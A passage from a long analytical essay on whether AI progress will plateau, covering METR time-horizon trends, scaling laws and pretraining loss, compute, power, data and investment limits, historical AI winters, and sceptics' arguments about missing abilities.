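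The gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work also seems to be growing. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company. But if this difference in growth rates lasts, AI's usefulness in ordinary jobs could level off while the time horizon keeps doubling. People who expect a stall would then be right about usefulness, which matters most to them.

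### A ceiling that lasted less than no time

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper.

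They fitted the 50% horizon in minutes and chose the curve with the smallest average squared error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for any model. In minutes, a curve that gives ten minutes for a model with a five-minute horizon is off by only five minutes. A curve that is 10 percent off for GPT-5 is off by almost 14 minutes, which counts more than seven times as much after squaring. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and very little on the six years of growth before them.

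An inflection point in early June 2025 also implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its maximum there. The longest measured horizon at the time was between o3's 92 minutes and the 110 minutes of Grok 4, which came out a month later. Doubling these gives a ceiling of roughly three to three and a half hours. The estimate can't be far off, since the fitted curve typically misses the data by only about five minutes.

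METR had already published a value above the ceiling on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, when it added Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Eleven days after the paper's date, it added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a wide confidence interval whose lower bound is also above the ceiling. A working week is more than ten times as long as the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and they said they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. They also warned that they had judged each curve only on the data used to fit it. Their logistic curve had the lowest error of those they tried, but a close fit to past data is worth little here. Their warning about fragility applies to their own curve at least as much as to METR's.

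### Plateaus that people called too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander used the paper as an example of a common mistake. He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens but argues that this doesn't show when it will. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in various countries were about to level off, and the rates kept falling. The World Energy Outlook made the same kind of error about solar power, forecasting that installations would stop accelerating just after each record year.

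For trends that nobody understands well, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Someone who comes across a trend at a random moment is unlikely to have arrived just before its end. Counted from 2019, the era of scaling has lasted seven years, so by this rule it has an even chance of lasting at least seven more. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22 percent, and the chance that it ends within four years is 36 percent.

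These figures depend heavily on which trend is being measured. The first model trained specifically to reason, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, 20 months before the essay. If reasoning models are a separate trend, the same formula gives a 55 percent chance that it ends within two years. Lindy's Law doesn't determine which starting date is right, and that is the main disagreement between the two sides. Alexander's examples are also all cases in which forecasters predicted a plateau too early. A fair estimate of how often such predictions fail would need to include the plateaus that forecasters predicted correctly and those that nobody predicted.

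Alexander includes one trend that did stop, the airspeed record. Its long rise was a series of S-curves, as propellers gave way to turbojets and later to other engines, each of which improved until it reached its own limit. The last limit was about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and the rise ended there because no government or company has wanted to pay for whatever would come next.

Ge and colleagues had described AI in the same way. Besides a logistic curve, they built a model in which an AI's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the pretrained base model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of such curves rises steeply as long as new ones keep taking off, and levels off after the last one passes its inflection point. Their fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. On this view, METR's straight line will continue only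 if researchers keep finding improvements as large as reasoning was.

The specific dates have not held up well. This version stays close to METR's exponential projection until July 2026. At a seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's time horizon would have grown to about seven hours by then. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 was already well above that by February, and prediction error in pretraining has kept falling since the supposed inflection for base models.

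Nobody can schedule a breakthrough, and seven years of regular doublings do not guarantee that a new method will arrive when the current one stops producing gains. But if the trend has already continued through one change of method without a pause, that is some evidence that companies with enough money and researchers tend to find new methods. A sceptic who thinks the next change will fail needs a reason that would not have applied equally well in 2024.

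### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Passenger aircraft are the usual example of a technology that people extrapolated too far. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 kilometres per hour. The Boeing 707 cruised at around 900 when it began carrying passengers in 1958. If speeds had kept growing at that rate, airliners would now fly at about 20,000 kilometres per hour, but they still cruise at around 900.

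Part of the reason is that shock waves form around an aircraft as it approaches the speed of sound, and drag rises so sharply that flying a little faster takes much more fuel. Concorde got past this barrier and carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because sonic booms were so loud. Only two airlines ever flew Concorde regularly on their own account. Most passengers preferred a cheap ticket to saving three or four hours, and manufacturers worked on fuel economy, range and safety instead of speed.

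AI has no known equivalent of the sound barrier. Prediction error has so far fallen smoothly as companies have added compute, with no point at which further gains suddenly required much more of it. Such a barrier could still appear. Engineers understood drag well enough to foresee the sound barrier, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence that would help them predict one in AI.

Even without such a barrier, AI progress could stall for economic reasons if the next improvement cost more than customers would pay for it. In air travel, each further increase in speed saves a passenger less time than the one before, and none of them shortens the wait at the airport. By contrast, an AI that can do 95 percent of a job still needs a person to work alongside it, so the last 5 percent may be worth more to an employer than the 20 percent before it. Buyers of AI are therefore less likely than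 air passengers were to decide that the present level is good enough. Regulation could still stop progress, as it helped to stop supersonic travel, if governments came to see more capable AI as too dangerous.

### The AI winters

AI research has stopped and started before. In the 1950s and 1960s, programs proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and leading researchers expected machines to match people within a generation. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a man can do. Funding began to decline the following year, when an American government committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators.

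In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten options at each step must consider ten billion sequences to plan ten steps ahead, and ten billion times as many to plan twenty. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on real ones, and faster computers could not help much. In the funding cuts known as the first AI winter, Britain withdrew most of its support outside a few universities. The US military's research agency also cut back, after Congress had told it to concentrate on projects with a direct military use.

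Lighthill expected specialized automation and computer models of the brain to keep progressing, but he doubted that the two could be joined in a general-purpose intelligent machine. In today's terms, he predicted useful narrow AI but no AGI, and he was right for about fifty years.

The combinatorial explosion still exists mathematically, but it no longer limits AI in the way Lighthill described, because a neural network can learn which options are worth trying. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players while examining a tiny fraction of possible games, and models that settle open mathematical problems do so without enumerating every possible proof.

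Interest returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules written down from interviews with specialists. One of them, XCON, chose the parts for customers' computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company millions of dollars. But such systems grew to thousands of rules that people had to write and keep up to date, and they failed badly on cases the rules didn't cover. In 1987 the market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed, because ordinary workstations had become just as good and cost less. AI funding fell again, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without the reasoning machines its planners had hoped for.

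Current models learn from data, so people no longer need to write knowledge down by hand. Brittleness has only partly gone away, and it is the technical weakness of the 1980s that most resembles a present one, models' limited ability to learn on the job.

Of the causes of the two AI winters, disappointment among funders could most easily recur. In both winters the systems worked, but not as well as their supporters had promised. In the 1970s a few government agencies paid for most of the research, so a single critical report could do great damage. Today the money comes from many companies and investors in several countries, and the companies' products have a great many users. That makes a sudden collapse less likely, but the sums are also far larger, and investors' expectations tend to rise and fall together.

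Ending the AI winters took more data and faster chips as well as money. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the central idea behind today's systems in 1958, with a simple neural network that learned from examples. Researchers worked out practical ways to train deeper networks during the 1980s, but neural networks only overtook other methods in image recognition in 2012, when researchers had enough data and fast enough chips to train large ones.

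## Diminishing returns and the supply of compute, data, power and money

Neural networks began to work well once researchers had enough data and fast enough chips, so a shortage of either could slow progress again. Larger training runs still produce better models, but each improvement takes far more compute than the last. How long companies can keep improving models this way depends on how quickly the returns shrink and when chips, electricity, data or money run short.

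### The scaling law

A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's prediction error, or loss, and its size, training data and training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to the fourth. They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every word in a text the model hasn't seen, and average the results. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that predicted every token correctly with complete certainty would have a loss of zero. Loss calculated this way is also called log-perplexity.

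In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss followed a simple formula when they used compute efficiently:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11 percent, because it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The next tenfold increase removes about 11 percent of what is left. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

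This formula can't hold forever, because it would eventually give a loss of almost zero. Nobody can predict text perfectly. "I really like" could just as well continue with "tennis", and nothing in the first three words would tell the model so. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind therefore fitted a formula with a floor in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss by only 6 percent, to 1.81, but it halves the distance to the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12. The floor is uncertain. The formula puts it at 1.69, but Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024 and got 1.82.

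Diminishing returns have been part of the trend from the beginning, so they don't show that it has ended. Pretraining could stall either because the loss stops following the scaling curve, which would be a surprise, or because companies stop scaling up when the next tenfold increase costs too much.

### Why small falls in loss matter

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's own models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use loss to set shared limits on how fast they advance. The models all predicted the same internal OpenAI code, which none had seen in training. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German AI news site, lists approximate losses and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The third column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability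 the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | usable chains of thought |
| Current models in November 2026 | below 0.8 | above 45% | large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |

The improvement from 40 to 47 percent applies to every token, so it compounds, which makes it a better return on billions of dollars than it sounds. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a fall of 0.15 in the loss makes the correct text e^15, or about three million, times more probable.

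Average loss also doesn't show which tokens a model has become better at predicting. Most tokens in a program are easy, such as the bracket that closes an expression, and a weak model already gets them right. Later falls in loss must therefore come mostly from hard tokens, such as those that depend on something defined a thousand lines earlier. Predicting these correctly is closer to what people mean by understanding the program.

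Small gains in reliability can matter just as much for an agent. If it can't repair its mistakes, cutting its error rate per step from 1 percent to 0.5 percent raises its chance of finishing a 100-step task from 37 to 61 percent.

However, no formula predicts which ability will appear at which loss. According to KIberblick, Pachocki expects a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 to bring more abilities that change the field, but doesn't know which ones. Loss could keep falling on schedule for years without models becoming able to learn a new job.

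### The scaling wall

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the reports with "there is no wall". In December Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because "we have but one internet". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was very expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for software developers within five months.

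Two years later, Stanford's AI100 panel of 12 experts reached a similar conclusion. Constantin reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that new, high-quality data is in short supply and compute for leading models costs too much. It expects further progress to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. The panel also warns that its report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

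OpenAI published its pretraining losses 12 days after the AI100 report. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from a Swedish site that has AI write its articles and an editor review them, gives METR's range as four to ten.

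The AI100 report and the loss record address different questions. The panel judged how scarce and expensive the inputs to scaling have become. OpenAI's chart shows the accuracy of its models by date but not how much compute each one used. Raschka, who takes the chart as proof that pretraining hasn't plateaued, would like to see the same data plotted against compute. Until OpenAI releases that, outsiders can't tell whether the recent gains were cheap or the company spent far more to get them. The two sources do conflict about the future, since a panel that expected loss to start falling several times faster would be unlikely to describe the inputs to scaling as running short.

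The loss record also supports the 2024 reports that pretraining at OpenAI had stopped delivering improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. The stall was not permanent, since pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3.

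### Acceleration or catching up

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a mundane explanation for the sudden change of pace. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known internally as Spud, which its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account the company fixed its problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and used chips it had already accumulated.

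The scaling law gives some support to the idea that OpenAI fell behind the trend and then caught up. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate for the largest runs, loss should fall by about 8 percent a year under Kaplan's formula, or roughly 0.07 a year from GPT-4's level. OpenAI's loss fell at less than a third of that rate until February 2026 and at more than twice that rate afterwards. The comparison is rough because Kaplan and colleagues measured older models on web text, while OpenAI measured its models on code.

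Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was almost flat. If something had suddenly made pretraining easier for everyone, the two companies' curves should have changed in more similar ways. AI's own contribution to research could still explain part of the change.

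The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Ord has also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would inflate their results on a test made of code. This objection is probably minor, because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of other companies' downloadable models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture and found that the three agreed closely.

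Even a perfectly measured loss would describe only part of a model's ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

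This may be why the faster fall in loss doesn't show up in broader measures. According to Techkoll, the capability indices from Epoch AI and METR both kept rising at the same pace in early 2026. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and that this skill can raise test scores while loss stays flat. If so, the indices rose for one reason before 2026 and partly for another since, and the rates happened to be similar.

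### One-off gains from reinforcement learning and inference

Much of the progress since 2024 came from two sources that started small, one of which was reinforcement learning. Suppose a company spends 100 units of compute on pretraining a model and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning a hundredfold only doubles the total, from 101 to 200, but another tenfold increase raises it to 1,100. After the hundredfold increase, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's whole supply of compute. xAI said in July 2025 that it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, so at least one company had already reached that point.

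The timing of past speed-ups fits a one-off gain. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series the pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, compares companies on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Neither company has doubled its rate twice. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, so its later speed-up needs no new explanation.

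Epoch AI found no acceleration on one measure, WeirdML, which hints that the gain may be narrow. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these, and scores have kept rising at the same steady rate as before.

If the gain had been short-lived, though, progress should have slowed by now. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in 2025, yet Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August of that year and GPT-5.2 Pro, which uses more compute on each answer, at 155 in December. METR's time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026. The gains from reinforcement learning may have begun to shrink, hidden by improvements in pretraining that overlapped with them during 2026.

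Inference compute also has a low base, but it has a different limit because the user pays for it again with every answer. If a task takes a person ten hours at $60 an hour, an AI that needs $700 of computing to do it is of little use to most employers. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that inference spending of this kind is not the main source of recent gains. A reader's comment on it proposes checking whether the cost of inference doubles faster than the length of the tasks AI can do. If it does, the AI's cost per hour of human work keeps rising and will eventually exceed a person's wage. But falling prices push the limit back. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test.

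### Chips and memory

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by the end of the decade. The uncertainty around each central estimate spans a factor of ten or more.

| Limiting input | Largest run by 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | about 10,000 times |
| Chips | about 50,000 times |
| Data | about 80,000 times |
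| Delays in moving data between chips | about 1,000,000 times |

On these figures, power runs out first. Ten thousand times GPT-4's training compute is roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so there would be room for one more step of that size. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training runs would reach that level around the end of 2028, under six years after GPT-4's release.

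AI chips have been scarce for most of the boom, even though their supply looks ample in the table. Besides a processor, a finished AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory and a packaging process that joins the two. Few companies can supply the memory or the packaging. Memory became much scarcer in late 2025, when manufacturers moved production from ordinary memory to the kind that AI uses. One of them, Micron, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

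A new chip factory takes years to build, so companies cannot end a shortage of chips or memory quickly, but high prices give manufacturers a reason to build. Such shortages are therefore more likely to cause delays of a year or two than a lasting ceiling. For now, AI companies can also get more chips by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops for factory space. The limit becomes harder once AI takes most of the world's most advanced chip production, because AI's supply can then grow only as fast as factory capacity.

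### Electricity and grid connections

The world as a whole has plenty of electricity for AI. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projected about 945 in 2030. Even the higher figure is just under 3 percent of global electricity consumption, and it includes computing unrelated to AI.

The difficulty is getting enough power to one place in time. A company can build a data center in two or three years, but the agency found that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. The agency estimated that these delays put about a fifth of planned data center projects at risk. Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, estimated in 2025 that the largest single training run would need between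 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030, roughly the output of 4 to 16 large nuclear reactors.

Companies can work around the limits of the grid by burning gas on site, building where power is already available, or splitting a training run among several locations, which is why Epoch AI's estimate for power has such a wide range. None of these helps much if local residents object. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Power is the input most likely to slow the growth of compute before 2030, and local opposition could make it do so sooner than engineering limits alone would.

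### Human writing and its substitutes

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have put about 300 trillion tokens of usable text on the public internet, and expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. Companies speed this up by training models on far more text than is compute-efficient, because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a large one trained briefly. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that leading models are trained on up to a hundred times the most compute-efficient amount of text.

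The quality of training data matters as well as the quantity. Patel and Han trained small models with the best public methods and the best public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, in every combination. Better datasets made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later ones drew on the whole web and used trained filters to select the useful parts. These gains may be smaller for large models, which can train on mediocre text without much harm.

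If data has been the main driver of progress, a shortage would be serious. Patel and Han write that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data (text generated by AI) helped only a little, because nobody is producing another internet's worth of text. They add that they have no particular reason to expect this, and they didn't test it.

The evidence on substitutes for new human-written text is mixed. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on fresh text, and that further repeats add less and less. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degrade when each generation trains only on the output of the last, because rare words and facts drop out. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this doesn't happen when developers add synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. In mathematics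 and programming, a computer can check synthetic examples and throw out the wrong ones.

OpenAI's record of test loss suggests that the shortage of human writing has not yet slowed progress much, since the sharpest improvement came in 2026, after years of warnings. But the test set consists of code, where synthetic data should work best. A shortage would probably show first in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically, such as history or law, so it would make AI's abilities more uneven instead of halting progress everywhere.

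### Investment and revenue

Money can buy most of the other inputs, so it may ultimately be the limit that matters. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion and had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That spending averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the revenue. The plan can work only if revenue grows very quickly or investors keep covering the difference.

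Constantin reports the AI100 panel's finding that investment in data centers and chips has surpassed earlier booms, while AI's effect doesn't appear in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. A company that doubles its capacity every year uses this year's income to build for next year's customers, so the lack of visible returns doesn't prove that the money is wasted. But it does mean that the growth of compute depends on investors' confidence as well as on sales.

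The cost of a single training run gives an idea of when money will become the constraint. Epoch AI found that the cost of leading runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If it kept growing at that rate from $500 million in early 2026, a run would cost around $17 billion in 2030 and $550 billion in 2034. Several companies could pay $17 billion today, but $550 billion would be a large investment even for a big national government, and no company could justify it unless AI was already earning trillions.

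### Must progress slow around 2030?

Benjamin Todd argues in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that AI has improved quickly because compute and the number of researchers have both grown much faster than the economy, which they cannot do for much longer. He estimates that between about 2028 and 2032, the next step will need more money, chips and power than anyone can supply at the old pace. Progress will then slow unless AI has become capable enough to fund its own expansion. The chance of reaching AGI in any given year would therefore be highest in the next few years and fall after that.

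Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a company with a fixed budget would need almost nine years to get ten times the compute, compared with about 17 months if its compute grew fivefold a year.

Better algorithms considerably reduce the effect of slower growth in compute. In 2024 Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is equivalent to getting 2.8 times as much out of each chip every year. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, this gives a 14-fold annual gain in "effective compute". If compute grew by only 50 percent a year after 2030, through better chips and modestly rising budgets, and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow about 4.2-fold a year. If each doubling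 of effective compute brings the same gain in ability, progress would continue at 54 percent of its earlier speed.

That is probably too hopeful, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments take compute. If the algorithmic gain also fell, to 1.5-fold a year, progress would run at about 31 percent of its old speed. METR's doubling time would lengthen from 110 days to about a year. Anyone waiting for a particular ability would notice the difference, but this would be a slowdown and not a stall. (AI that does AI research could raise the algorithmic rate instead.)

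Ivanov offers a check that doesn't rely on these assumptions. Among 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability rose by 6.9 points a year for models with the same pretraining loss. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. So if pretraining had stopped, progress might have continued at about half its actual speed (plausibly 35 to 75 percent). But the sample covers only 18 months, during which reinforcement learning was still growing from a low base.

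Falling costs also help because an ability that is too expensive to use in 2030 could be cheap by 2032, even if no company trains a larger model, and the revenue from it could pay for more chips. Todd's argument allows for this, since AI that earns enough money loosens the constraint on investment. That AI doesn't have to be general, since a system that wrote most of the world's software and could do nothing else might still finance another tenfold increase.

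In Todd's second branch, if time horizons kept doubling every 110 days until the start of 2030, they would pass forty years of human work. An AI with such a horizon that still wasn't general would clearly lack something that more compute had not provided. A shortage of compute after 2030 would then not be the main reason AGI was late, and ending it might not bring AGI much closer. The bottleneck argument matters most if the trend has already slowed before 2030 and AI still needs a tenfold or hundredfold increase in compute to become general, just when such increases start to take longer.

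### Shocks from outside

All these estimates assume no major disruption to the world economy. The most obvious threat is a war over Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors, including most of those used for AI. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output.

The effect on AI would be large and fairly quick, because so much of its hardware is new. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, more than half of the compute in use is less than a year old. If deliveries stopped for three years, companies would have about a twelfth of the compute they would otherwise have. They could still move some of their existing chips from serving customers to training.

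TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Replacing its Taiwanese factories would take longer, since everyone would want the same machines and engineers at once. A delay of five to ten years seems plausible. The war would delay AGI for decades only if it did lasting damage to the economies that could rebuild the industry.

A financial crash is more likely than a war and would probably do less harm. Constantin cites the AI100 panel's figure that Nvidia accounted for more than 15 percent of the gains in American share prices in 2025, so a loss of confidence in AI would spread well beyond the companies that build it. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Many internet and telecoms companies went bankrupt, but the number of people online kept rising, and later companies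 bought the unused fiber-optic cable cheaply.

AI chips left over from a crash would be less useful than leftover cable, which lasts for decades. After about five years, a chip uses so much more electricity than newer chips for the same work that it is often not worth running. If a crash cut orders for two or three years, researchers would have plenty of cheap compute at first, but the supply would later shrink and age. They would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that need less compute.

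## Whether current methods lack something general intelligence needs

No amount of compute will produce general AI if current methods lack something it needs. Many sceptics think they do, and their arguments share a form:

1. General intelligence requires some ability, X.
2. Current methods cannot produce X at any scale.
3. Scaling current methods will therefore end short of general intelligence.

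Sceptics disagree about what current methods lack. Whatever they name, an opponent can deny that general intelligence requires it or point to a current system that has it. The meaning of "current methods" also changes over time. In 2020 it meant a transformer that predicted text. It now covers reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning, and software that lets a model keep notes and run programs. An objection that was correct about the 2020 systems could therefore be wrong about today's.

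In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, 76 percent of the 475 respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities and about a fifth in corporate research. They were volunteers, so their answers may not represent the field, and few of them can have seen the leading companies' unreleased models.

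At the time of the survey, reasoning models were six months old, and the longest time horizon METR had measured was under an hour. Much of the progress since has come from scaling up methods that already existed, which is evidence against the view that those methods would soon stop producing gains. But the survey question was about AGI, and no system yet meets the stricter definitions, so the 76 percent may still be right. The survey also doesn't show which missing ability the respondents had in mind.

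### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a model of how the physical world behaves. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain. That adds up to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The child learns from this visual data that unsupported things fall and that hidden objects still exist, facts people rarely write down because everyone knows them.

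LeCun proposes systems that predict an abstract summary of what comes next in a video. He doesn't think predicting video the way language models predict text would solve the problem, because nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a model that tries to get each pixel right wastes most of its capacity. Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist until late 2025, trained a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up objects it had not seen before.

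At least one of LeCun's predictions about what models can learn from text was wrong. In January 2022 he said that no model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions 14 months later. Text evidently contains more information about physics than he thought, if only indirectly.

In the comparison with a child, the byte count also greatly overstates how much there is to learn from vision, because successive moments are nearly identical. People born blind develop general intelligence without this visual data, though they do have touch. LeCun's argument is most convincing for robots, which must anticipate how a shirt will fold or a full cup will spill. If AGI means matching people at mental work, a system could be poor at such physical predictions and still qualify.

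### Reliable abstraction

Gary Marcus has argued for much longer that neural networks don't reliably learn abstract rules. In the late 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones. A person who sees 2 become 2 and 4 become 4 will guess that 7 becomes 7. The network got odd numbers wrong because every even binary number ends in 0, so the part responsible for the last digit had learned to always produce 0. The network had fitted the examples perfectly without learning the rule that the output equals the input.

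Today's models are much larger, but researchers have found failures that look similar. In 2025 a team at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The models did well with a few discs and failed completely with more, even when the researchers gave them the method. Critics replied that the test was partly unfair. Moving 15 discs takes 32,767 steps, more than the models had room to write out, and the same models could easily write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs.

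That reply answers much of Marcus's objection. A program is an abstract rule in his sense, because it treats every input alike. Marcus argued in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that scaling is not enough for AGI, and he has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games it was playing. In one game, it used its own shorthand to track the level, the direction of a rotating hub and the lengths of several mechanisms.

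Symbolic methods can help. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a program with no neural network that solves 13.33 percent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test, for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard. Language-model agents that write a program for each puzzle, test it and revise it have done much better, reaching 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026).

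Marcus may therefore have been right that general intelligence needs symbols, but wrong that language models could not supply them. He now says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. That worry is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim that language models lack the ability.

### Learning a new game

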